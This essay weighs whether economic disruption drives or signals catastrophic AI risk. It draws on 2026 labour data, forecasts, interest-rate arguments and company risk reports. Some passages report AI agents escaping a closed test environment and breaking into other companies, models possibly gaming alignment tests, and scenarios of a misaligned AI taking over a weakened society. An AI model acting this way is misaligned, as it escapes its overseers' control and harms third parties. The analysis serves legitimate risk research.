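*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts accumulative risk with the single decisive catastrophe that people usually imagine, such as a superintelligent system taking over. In accumulative risk, many AI systems each do limited damage, and the different kinds of damage make one another worse. Society slowly loses its ability to cope, until a shock it would once have survived causes a permanent collapse. Climate change is similar in that it results from many emissions that each have little effect.

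Kasirzadeh illustrates accumulative risk with a "perfect storm" scenario set in 2040, after five kinds of harm have built up. Propaganda and faked videos have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals take over household devices and use them to attack power grids, while small laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Governments watch their citizens so closely that trust has broken down. People censor themselves, and AI systems single some of them out unfairly. In the economy, AI has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and trade has split into an American bloc and a Chinese one.

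Then a cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Billions of people lose electricity, financial markets crash and riots break out. After years of propaganda, people can't agree on what is happening or whom to trust. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail because conditions have changed so much. Governments are too busy at home to help one another, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

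The hardest part to believe is that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more interconnected, so trouble spreads quickly, as it did with COVID-19. But world output was back above its 2019 level by 2021. Connections between countries also helped repair the damage, for example by letting countries buy vaccines from one another.

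### Removing the economic harm

To see how much the story depends on economic disruption, suppose that in 2040 nearly everyone still has a job, wages are rising and wealth is no more concentrated than it is today. Attackers could still shut down the power grids, because they would need only capable AI and badly protected devices. Markets would still crash, but because of the blackouts. Propaganda and distrust would still hinder repairs. But fewer people would be angry enough to riot, households would have more savings, and governments would have more money to spend on recovery.

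Whether civilisation would still collapse without economic disruption depends on the size of the shock. In an invented example, a healthy society can survive any shock smaller than 100, and each of the five harms lowers that limit by 12. The limit is 40 with all five harms and 52 without the economic one. Economic disruption therefore changes the outcome only for shocks between 40 and 52, because society survives smaller shocks and collapses under larger ones either way.

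The range is wider if the harms make one another worse, as Kasirzadeh expects. If removing the economic harm also reduced the effect of each of the other four from 12 to 8, the limit would rise to 68. Nobody has measured any of these quantities, and Kasirzadeh suggests computer simulations as a next step. The scenario is therefore a reason to think economic disruption could matter, but it doesn't establish how much.

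### The polycrisis model

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, makes a related argument in which AI causes several distinct harms. Together these do much more damage than they would separately, and the total is large enough to cause an existential catastrophe, or to be one.

Bales, a philosopher at Oxford, claims only that each step is plausible enough to be worth investigating, much as NASA engineers study how a mission could fail without expecting it to. Bales deliberately leaves out ways that AI might help, such as improving defences against hackers. The paper helps identify dangers, but it can't show that things are likely to go wrong overall.

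The argument depends mainly on four ways that AI could weaken a society's ability to deal with problems. They don't all depend on economic harm:

| What weakens society | Would it still happen without economic disruption? |
|---|---|
| Unemployment and inequality turn people against the political system | Mostly not |
| Repeated attacks and accidents use up money, staff and attention | Yes |
| Wealth protects powerful people from the harm, so they do little about it | Partly, because large inequalities already exist |
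| Disinformation prevents people from agreeing on what is wrong | Yes |

For the first of these, Bales draws on work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. As inequality grows, more people try to join the elite, both to avoid falling behind and to gain power, but there isn't room for them all. Some of those who fail try to overthrow the people in charge, and they find supporters among others who have lost out. AI could produce many such people if it took the jobs of lawyers, programmers and managers.

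There is some historical evidence that economic disruption can contribute to other catastrophes, though it doesn't make them inevitable. The Nazi party won under 3% of the German vote in 1928 and 37% in July 1932, after unemployment had risen to around six million. Hitler took power six months later, and in 1939 he started a war that killed tens of millions of people. Most historians think the Depression helped him, though Germany's defeat in 1918 and its weak democratic institutions also mattered. The United States went through the same Depression and remained a democracy.

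Institutions can become too overloaded to deal with other threats even without an economic crisis. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the British health system at times had little capacity left for anything else. Frequent cyberattacks or outbreaks of engineered disease could overload institutions in the same way in a country with full employment.

Bales suggests that a weakened society could end up with a few people holding extreme power, or with AI systems making most important decisions in a process much like gradual disempowerment. A misaligned AI could also take over more easily, because people would be slower to notice the danger and agree on a response, and AI systems might already control a great deal. A less capable AI could then succeed, and because the attempt would be less risky, an AI might try even if it wanted power only moderately.

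Without the economic harm, all this would be less likely but still possible, since exhaustion and disinformation could also leave a society unable to resist. Jedlička's objection that people would organise and push back applies here too, but Bales has a partial answer, because exhausted people who can't agree on the facts are bad at organising.

### How bad could the economic shock be?

Chen's stress test, published in March 2026, describes how AI could cause a severe recession. A company replaces some of its staff with AI because AI is cheaper. Its former employees then spend less, which reduces other companies' sales. Those companies cut costs by replacing more of their own staff, and spending falls again. AI can also create new kinds of work, so the result depends on whether it creates jobs as fast as it removes them.

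In the model, workers spend 85 cents of every dollar they earn, and owners of capital spend 15 cents. If $100 billion of income moved from wages to profits, spending would fall by $70 billion. Chen acknowledges that estimates for real owners are 30 to 40 cents, which would reduce the fall to between $45 billion and $55 billion. The 15-cent figure is one of several deliberately pessimistic assumptions in the stress test.

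The American economy might be especially vulnerable because the people whose jobs are most exposed to AI also do much of the spending. The top fifth of earners account for about 59% of consumer spending, though estimates range from 47% to 65%. If they lost a tenth of their income and cut their spending in proportion, consumer spending would fall by about 6%, compared with 5% in the recession of 2007–09.

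Loan defaults would then rise faster than incomes fell. Chen considers a reliable borrower whose income is 1.5 times their debt payments and who has about a 2% chance of defaulting in a year. A permanent 20% loss of income raises that chance to 18%, and a 30% loss raises it to 40%. This could cause a national crisis only if many such borrowers lost income at the same time and could not renegotiate their loans.

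Chen simulated ten years without any government response. When AI capability grew by 5% a year, the labour share declined slowly, much as it has in recent decades. At 20% annual growth, consumer spending fell by 5–12%, and at 40% it fell by 15–30%. Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with randomly chosen parameter values. In a typical run, new jobs absorbed the displaced workers, but about 14% of runs ended with demand more than 30% too low. The 14% figure depends on the range of values Chen allowed, so it isn't the probability of a real crisis.

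The model's tipping point is a particular reason for caution. Chen argues that job losses start to feed on themselves once AI capability grows faster than

g* = f′ × (1 − βc) / (βc)

Here c is the share of wages that workers spend (0.85), β is how strongly companies respond to falling sales by automating (0.30), and f′ is how readily AI replaces workers (0.15). These values give a threshold of about 44% a year, and new jobs would raise it. Chen presents growth of 40% as an example of runaway job losses, even though it is below the formula's threshold. The simulations are better evidence that such a spiral is possible than of when it would start.

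There is also little evidence that the spiral has begun. Across 22 occupational groups, wages grew more slowly from 2019 to 2023 in those more exposed to AI, but this was already true from 2015 to 2019, before ChatGPT existed. The extra slowdown after 2019 could easily be chance, and employment showed no clear relationship with exposure to AI.

Governments could prevent much of the damage. In the simulation with 20% growth, payments worth 10% of output keep the labour share above 40% if they start within six months. If the government waits more than two years and pays only 3%, the labour share falls by more than two-fifths. New programmes like this usually take one to three years to pass and set up, so governments would probably have to prepare them in advance to respond fast enough.

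A 30% fall in spending would be terrible, but it would not by itself kill millions of people or put AI in control. Chen treats such a crisis and a loss of control as independent, but they might be connected. In Chen's model, companies automate faster when sales fall, so a recession could lead them to hand work to AI before checking that it was safe. But a recession could also delay dangerous AI, because training the most advanced models costs a great deal and investors who had just lost money on software companies might refuse to pay for it.

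### Disruption as a warning

A sudden wave of layoffs would show voters how capable AI had become. They might demand that governments slow it down, and politicians who had ignored warnings about extinction would find millions of unemployed people much harder to ignore. Bales mentions a similar possibility in a footnote, that dramatic accidents involving AI might lead to careful regulation and so prevent other harm.

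Whether economic disruption makes catastrophe more likely overall depends on how likely it is to prompt a useful response. Suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10% without disruption. Disruption would raise it to 15% if governments did nothing useful, because society would be weaker, and lower it to 5% if they regulated AI well. In this example, disruption reduces the overall risk only if the chance of good regulation is above 50%.

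Economic disruption might not lead to rules that prevent other AI catastrophes, because people tend to regulate whatever has just hurt them. Bank failures during the Depression led the United States to insure bank deposits, and the 2008 financial crisis led to stricter rules for banks. Mass layoffs would probably lead to unemployment benefits, taxes on automation or laws protecting certain jobs. These could help workers and might slow the spread of AI through offices, but they wouldn't stop a company from using a dangerous model for its own research. A government desperate for growth might even encourage companies to develop AI faster.

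### What prompted the calls for a slowdown in 2026?

Calls to slow down AI became much more prominent in 2026, although the United States had no unemployment crisis. Unemployment was 4.0% in November (HRD America, December 2026, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*). This suggests that people can take the dangers of AI seriously before it disrupts the economy.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI development. They wanted the option of more time to deal with new risks, improve security and strengthen oversight. These aims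 are broad enough to cover economic risks, but their main reason was that AI might improve "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems" (quoted in thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces all 70 public comments from signatories, copied on the day the statement appeared. Only three clearly mention effects on jobs or the economy. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic lists labour markets among several things at risk, Nate Kratzer of Meta wants society to have time to deal with "economic and cultural shocks", and Dylan Moore of OpenAI wants time to understand AI's economic and social effects. A fourth warns more vaguely about changing the economy too quickly. Far more comments concern competition between companies or countries, misuse, or losing control. Those who commented may not be typical of the signatories, and well-paid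 AI researchers may worry less about unemployment than other people do.

Some of them had, however, seen AI transform their own work. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote code with only some help from Claude a year before the statement, but now writes none. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the early stage of training Anthropic's models, says the models do more of that work every month. Neither describes losing a job, and changes inside a few companies hardly affect national statistics. But seeing AI take over their tasks was part of what alarmed them. Economic change can therefore serve as a warning to the people closest to it long before it becomes economic disruption.

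Security incidents mattered too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the months before the statement. In April, Anthropic revealed how good Claude Mythos was at hacking, and in June the company called for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The statement appeared a week later, and one signatory, Walker Smith of Meta, called the escape a clear warning sign. The organisers may well have started work before the escape, so the escape probably does more to explain some of the support for the statement than to explain why the statement was written.

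According to Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, two developments persuaded Amodei in September that companies should slow down: AI's growing role in building better AI, and the attack on Hugging Face, in which agents attacked targets that nobody had given them. Economic disruption was not one of them, though Amodei (2026) still lists "serious economic disruption" among AI's risks in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He already expected AI to eliminate many jobs, and that expectation hadn't led him to call for a slowdown.

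*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists five principles for legislation proposed in November: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and control over the general pace of progress. All five concern how companies develop and test AI, and none is a policy for displaced workers.

State politicians gave a similar reason for asking companies to coordinate a slowdown. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) in September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called recent misbehaviour by AI models a "warning shot" and said they feared for the digital systems that society depends on.

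Concern about jobs probably played a larger part in the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026). Although these measures target dangerous AI more directly than unemployment, Sanders has campaigned for workers for decades, and in October 2025 his Senate staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years. A ban on superintelligence would also protect some of those jobs. Even in this case, the concern was mostly about future job losses.

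Fast progress and a few break-ins by AI systems were enough to alarm many of the people who build AI, even without an economic crisis. The break-ins were also a more specific warning than layoffs would have been, because they showed that AI could attack real companies without being told to. The calls for a slowdown therefore focused on testing and controlling AI, whereas a wave of layoffs might have turned attention to benefits and retraining.

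They had much less effect on what governments and companies did. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported at the end of November that American legislation had largely stalled. The Sanders and Casar bill has not become law. Anthropic did delay training its next model by at least six weeks, and Amodei said no particular incident had prompted this. But *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (AI Futures Project, December 2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

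Real economic disruption might have produced a stronger response, and one year without it can't rule that out. Democrats take control of Congress in January after an election in which, Stanton reports, voters showed they were unhappy about AI. Their fears include mass unemployment as well as cyberattacks and extinction, so politicians might win support for strict limits on AI by promising to protect jobs. Those limits would reduce the risk of other catastrophes only if they also covered the models companies keep for their own use.

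## Does a stable economy show that the risk is low?

When people called for an AI slowdown in 2026, most American economic statistics looked fairly ordinary. Sceptics could reply that if AI were close to endangering civilisation, it would already be doing millions of people's jobs. This reply could be right even if disruption doesn't cause catastrophe, as long as a calm economy is evidence of safety. The strength of that evidence depends on how calm the economy really is and whether it would look different if dangerous AI were close.

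### Jobs and investment in late 2026

The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, which is low by historical standards. But HRD America also reported that payrolls had shrunk by 6,000 and that hiring had stalled. Chen considers this kind of job loss the hardest to spot.

Companies attribute few layoffs to AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month. The count could be too high, because blaming AI may sound better to investors than admitting that sales are weak. It could also be too low, because it leaves out companies that stop hiring instead of laying people off. Goldman thinks AI is reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and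 parts of the technology industry. It also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

If AI is replacing people, young office workers are a likely place to see it first, because AI can do much of the routine work that employers used to give them. Researchers in three countries looked for this in 2026 and came to different conclusions:

- In the United States, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.
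- In France, the Banque de France (October 2026), in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. It found no discernible fall in the total number of people employed.
- In Canada, the national statistics office found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Head Topics (November 2026), in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*, reported that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI.

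The Canadian result suggests that something other than AI explains at least part of young people's difficulties there. A general slump can't easily explain the American and French gaps, since both studies compare jobs more exposed to AI with less exposed ones. But a problem specific to the exposed industries could, such as software companies hiring heavily during the pandemic and then cutting back when interest rates rose. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), which uses payroll data from ADP, shows only modest differences in employment between more and less exposed workers overall, and clearer differences at ages 22 to 25. AI has probably made it harder for some young people to start a career, but it hasn't yet caused large job losses in any of the three countries.

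AI's effect on investment is much easier to see. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* puts American spending on AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of output in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7%. AI has also changed how people work, without necessarily leaving them unemployed. Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,106 employed Americans, and one in five said AI now does work they once handed to a coworker or contractor.

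The Federal Reserve (2026) concluded in a July note that total output and employment showed "limited signs of broad-based transformation", though some parts of the economy showed real effects. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found measurable productivity gains in narrow tasks, but only early and mixed evidence of gains across the whole economy.

### Twelve signs of a transformation

A few bad years for graduates would be a much smaller change than the one some AI researchers predict. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* looks for the larger change, which it defines as a transformation at least as significant as the Industrial Revolution but much faster. The project, now called the Transformation Tracker (formerly the Takeoff Tracker), follows 12 indicators, three of which come from a list the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2021.

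| Evidence of transformation, 1 July 2026 | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | Capital's share of income; software and research as a share of business assets |
| Mild | Real interest rates; computing equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research assets; electricity generation |
| Neutral | Growth of output, of output per hour worked, and of output that extra labour and capital don't explain; energy consumption; two measures of how much of a product's price goes to owners of capital along its whole supply chain |

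In the version stored in June, seven indicators were neutral, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. Real interest rates have since moved from neutral to mild. In both versions, the researchers say that rates are high but not decisively outside their historical range, so the change may mean only that rates crossed a threshold.

To classify an indicator, the researchers fit a straight-line trend to its values up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. They then simulate how the indicator might have moved by chance after 2019 if the trend had gone flat in 2010, and compare its latest one-year average with the simulations. An average in the top 5% counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one in the next 15% counts as mild evidence. An average in the bottom 20% would be evidence against a transformation, and anything else is neutral.

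Even if nothing had changed, about one indicator in five would land in the top two categories by chance, which is two or three of the 12. Six are in those categories, and none is in the bottom one. If the indicators were independent, chance would produce six or more only about one time in 50. But several overlap, since three involve software or computing equipment, so they tend to rise together.

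Comparing indicators with a flat trend also makes a big difference, because an indicator that has been rising since the 1990s would count as evidence of transformation if it just kept rising. The researchers chose this deliberately because they count a trend's persistence as evidence too. But they describe both strong results as continuations of historical upward trends, so neither is good evidence that recent AI has changed anything. The three growth measures, which ought to rise sharply in a transformation, are all neutral. The researchers see "no decisive evidence of transformation at present".

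### What economists expect from powerful AI

The economy might still look ordinary after AI becomes far more capable. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), reports a survey that asked people to forecast AI's effect on the American economy. According to a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey with several universities, the respondents were 69 academic economists, 52 AI company employees and AI policy researchers, 38 people with a record of very accurate forecasts, and 401 members of the public. They answered between mid-October 2025 and the end of February 2026.

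Respondents first gave forecasts based on their own expectations about AI, then gave forecasts assuming "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms all software engineers, runs businesses as well as a highly competent chief executive and creates important new technologies by itself, while robots do nearly all household and factory tasks faster than people. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. They gave a 47% chance to a moderate scenario, in which AI can do programming tasks that would take a person five days and can run partly autonomous laboratories.

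| | Economists' own expectations | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Output growth per year | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Output in 2050 | $43.7 trillion | $54.7 trillion |
| Adults working or looking for work in 2050 (62.6% in 2025) | 58% | 55% |

The median respondent in each of the five groups expected growth of 2.5%, compared with typical official and private forecasts of 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run. In the rapid scenario, experts as a whole forecast growth of around 4%, slightly above the economists' figure. AI would account for about half of the fall in the share of adults working or looking for work, equivalent to around 10 million lost jobs. Economists also expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050, a level last seen in 1939.

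These would be big changes, but most have precedents. The American economy grew at more than 3.5% a year from 1992 to 2001, and the 6% unemployment that economists forecast in the rapid scenario is lower than the rate in the years after the 2008 financial crisis. Economists gave several reasons for not expecting larger changes. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, some expected AI to spread slowly, and power plants and data centres take years to build. An ageing population and trade wars could also slow growth. Some pointed out that no developed country has ever sustained growth of 10% or more.

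If the economists are right about the rapid scenario, a stable economy is poor evidence of safety. AI that can run a company and outperform every software engineer would have many of the abilities that Carlsmith's argument requires, yet growth would be no faster than in the 1990s. Anyone who cites these forecasts to argue that AI will have modest economic effects therefore can't easily treat such effects as a sign that AI is harmless.

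The forecasts could be much too low. Economists were very unsure of them, and their typical 80% range for growth in 2050 in the rapid scenario was 1% to 7%. The survey also closed before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mainly about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. This uncertainty makes it hard to know how reassuring a stable economy should be.

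### A worked example

The starting figures in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI able to cause a catastrophe is near. If it is near, there is a 50% chance that people would already have seen large economic disruption. If it isn't near, the chance of such disruption is still 10%, because less capable AI could also put many people out of work.

Of 100 hypothetical worlds that match this description, dangerous AI is near in 20, and 10 of those 20 have a calm economy. It isn't near in the other 80, and 72 of those have a calm economy. Someone who sees a calm economy must be in one of these 82 worlds, and dangerous AI is near in 10 of them. Seeing a calm economy therefore lowers the probability that dangerous AI is near from 20% to about 12%.

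| Chance of visible disruption by now if dangerous AI is near | Chance that it is near, given a calm economy |
|---|---|
| 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 100% | 0% |

In the first row, disruption is equally likely whether or not dangerous AI is near, so a calm economy is not evidence either way. In the last row, disruption is strictly necessary. Only in that case could a calm economy rule out the danger completely, and the disruption would also have to come before dangerous AI was near. If it could come in the last few months before a catastrophe, the economy could be calm today even if dangerous AI were near.

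Anyone very reassured by a calm economy therefore needs a reason to think the figure in the first column is close to 100%. Christiano, and Erdil and Barnett, argue that economic change would come first, which supports a fairly high figure. The economists' forecasts support a lower one, as does the evidence from 2026. That year, AI found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet and took on about a quarter of one leading company's AI research, while national unemployment stayed around 4%. Neither ability is enough for a catastrophe, but AI acquired both without visibly disrupting the economy, so it might acquire more dangerous abilities the same way.

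The figure also depends on the kind of catastrophe. AI that helps a few people make a pathogen could be available for years without affecting employment, so a stable economy is almost no evidence about that danger. It is much better evidence about gradual disempowerment, which consists partly of economic change, but it shows only that the process hasn't gone far, and the process may already have started. Capital's share of income is one of the two indicators for which Stanford's tracker shows strong evidence.

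In the original example, seeing large disruption would raise the probability from 20% to 56%, a much bigger change than the fall to 12%. It can therefore make sense to treat sudden economic change as a warning without treating its absence as proof that the risk is low. Each additional calm month also doesn't reduce the probability by the same amount. If slow adoption by employers explains why the economy was calm in November, it probably explains December too.

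### How output figures can mislead

Even an enormous increase in what AI can produce might not raise the growth rate much. Statisticians calculate growth in output by averaging the growth of everything a country produces, weighting each product by its share of spending. If a product becomes so cheap that people spend little on it, a huge increase in its quantity adds little to the average.

The economist Philip Trammell, who works on Stanford's tracker, illustrates this with an imaginary economy that makes two goods. After a breakthrough in automation, productivity in making the first good eventually doubles every year. Each doubling halves the price and people buy twice as much, so they keep spending 1/67 of their money on it. They spend the other 66/67 on a newer good, whose production has stopped growing. Output growth is then

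(1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) ≈ 1.5% a year.

Output in this economy grew by 2% a year before the breakthrough. Automation has made everyone much better off, and yet growth has slowed.

The example is less useful as a warning about the period before a catastrophe, because it includes an enormous boom that would be obvious in the statistics. The newer good gains its large share of spending over 14 years in which productivity in making both goods grows by 30% a year and output grows about as fast. The example applies to a calm economy only if AI is improving something that already takes a small share of spending, and that share stays small.

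So far, spending on AI has followed a different pattern. Epoch AI found that computing infrastructure's share of American output has doubled, so companies have responded to better and cheaper AI by spending more on it. If that continued, AI would have a growing effect on measured output. Trammell doesn't think his example is a strong reason to expect slow growth. He thinks sufficiently advanced AI would probably push world growth above 10% a year eventually. But he argues that growth has no necessary connection with what technology can do, so it isn't a substitute for measuring AI's abilities.

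Official figures also leave out some of what AI already contributes. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States but has other companies make them, mostly abroad. Epoch AI calculates that the statistics miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States, which has made US growth look about 0.3 percentage points lower than it is. The gap could reach 2 percentage points by 2028.

Output figures also exclude the benefit people get from a product beyond what they pay for it, which is large when the product is free. Stanford HAI cites an estimate that generative AI gave American consumers $172 billion of this benefit a year by early 2026, around 0.6% of national output. Both omissions are too small to hide an economic transformation today, but the Nvidia gap could make the early stages of one harder to recognise.

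### What interest rates might reveal

Employment and output show what has already happened, while interest rates depend partly on what people expect. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that long-term rates should rise if people expect powerful AI soon, whether they think it will make them rich or kill them.

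People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save today, because extra money will matter less to them then. People who expect to be dead have little reason to save either. In both cases, they will lend only if borrowers pay them more. In a standard model, the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) is roughly

r = ρ + θg + m

Here ρ is the return people want just for waiting, g is the growth they expect in their consumption, θ is how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer, and m is the yearly chance of extinction. Suppose ρ is 1%, θ is 1, g is 2% and m is zero. The interest rate is then 3%. If people came to expect growth of 20%, it would rise to 21%. If they still expected growth of 2% but saw a 5% chance of extinction each year, it would rise to 8%.

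The argument is appealing because it covers even Yudkowsky's case, in which output stays on trend until the end. Interest rates would still rise beforehand if people expected it. The paper also presents evidence from many countries that long-term real rates tend to be higher when people expect faster growth.

Current rates suggest that few savers expect either outcome soon. If savers shared Christiano's estimate of a 10% chance of a takeover in the next year, and thought it would kill them or make their savings worthless, they would want about 11 percentage points more interest to lend money for a year. Stanford's tracker, which uses the real rate on ten-year American government bonds, shows only mild evidence of a change.

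But interest rates reflect only what investors believe, and investors may be wrong about AI. The American stock market reached a record high on 19 February 2020, almost three weeks after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency over the new coronavirus. It then lost about a third of its value in less than five weeks. Most investors missed the warning, even though they had strong financial reasons to predict the pandemic's effects.

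Investors have less incentive to predict extinction than to predict an economic boom. Someone who expects extinction and thinks interest rates are too low can bet that they will rise, but the bet pays off only if other investors come to agree while everyone is still alive. They could instead borrow money and spend it now, but lenders limit how much one person can borrow. Market prices are therefore probably better at revealing an expected boom than an expected catastrophe.

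Some people might also respond to powerful AI by saving more, which would push interest rates down. Workers who expected to lose their wages would want savings to live on, and others might want to own as much as possible before AI took over most work. Rates also often change for ordinary reasons. The real rate on ten-year American bonds rose by more than three percentage points between late 2021 and late 2023, mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. In the formula above, a 1% yearly risk of extinction would add just one point, which would be very hard to distinguish from such changes.

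### Examining the AI systems themselves

Researchers can also look for danger directly by testing what AI systems can do, how they behave and whether their developers could stop them. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from models it had by 15 July. In it, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. National economic statistics hardly changed over those months.

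Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its rating on several claims. Anthropic's models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. The misalignment that Anthropic knows about should do little harm, and Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour. If known misalignment, or misalignment that appears only in certain situations, led a model to attempt something catastrophic, safeguards would probably limit the damage. The report also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models might recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, or suddenly gain dangerous abilities as they grow.

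Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples withheld from the public version.

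The review was fairly light. METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could have blocked publication, although it removed nothing. The review is still much more relevant to takeover risk than the unemployment rate is, because METR considered whether the models could cause a catastrophe and what might stop them.

METR's main reason for reassurance may not last. If models are safe because their abilities are limited, they become less safe as they improve, unless safeguards or alignment improve too. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that the abilities AI needs to speed up AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same month, METR agreed that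 the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning about automated research.

METR's verdict and the calm economy also partly overlap as evidence. If AI still can't do long, difficult projects reliably, that would help explain both why employers have kept their staff and why METR thinks a catastrophic attack is unlikely. Someone who has already lowered their estimate of the danger because of METR's judgement about capabilities should therefore lower it less for a calm economy than in the worked example.

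Direct investigation can uncover problems that would never affect economic statistics such as employment or growth. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that its filters against biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors over the 11 months ending in April 2026.

The value of a reassuring safety test, like that of a calm economy, depends on how likely the same result would be if the danger were real. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, thinks nobody can yet judge this well (*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). She writes that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to take control. Models may do well on alignment tests because training has taught them to game the tests. Cotra also thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead,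 because AI that improves itself might suddenly become much more capable.

Cotra proposes that companies and outside investigators publish much more of their evidence, so that other scientists can judge it and competitors can copy safety methods that work. This would also make it easier to notice when an investigator was too lenient. Cotra accepts that companies will need to keep some information secret.

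AI developers currently keep a great deal secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company's private information, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. It acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even readers who trust METR completely can't check whether they would have interpreted it the same way.
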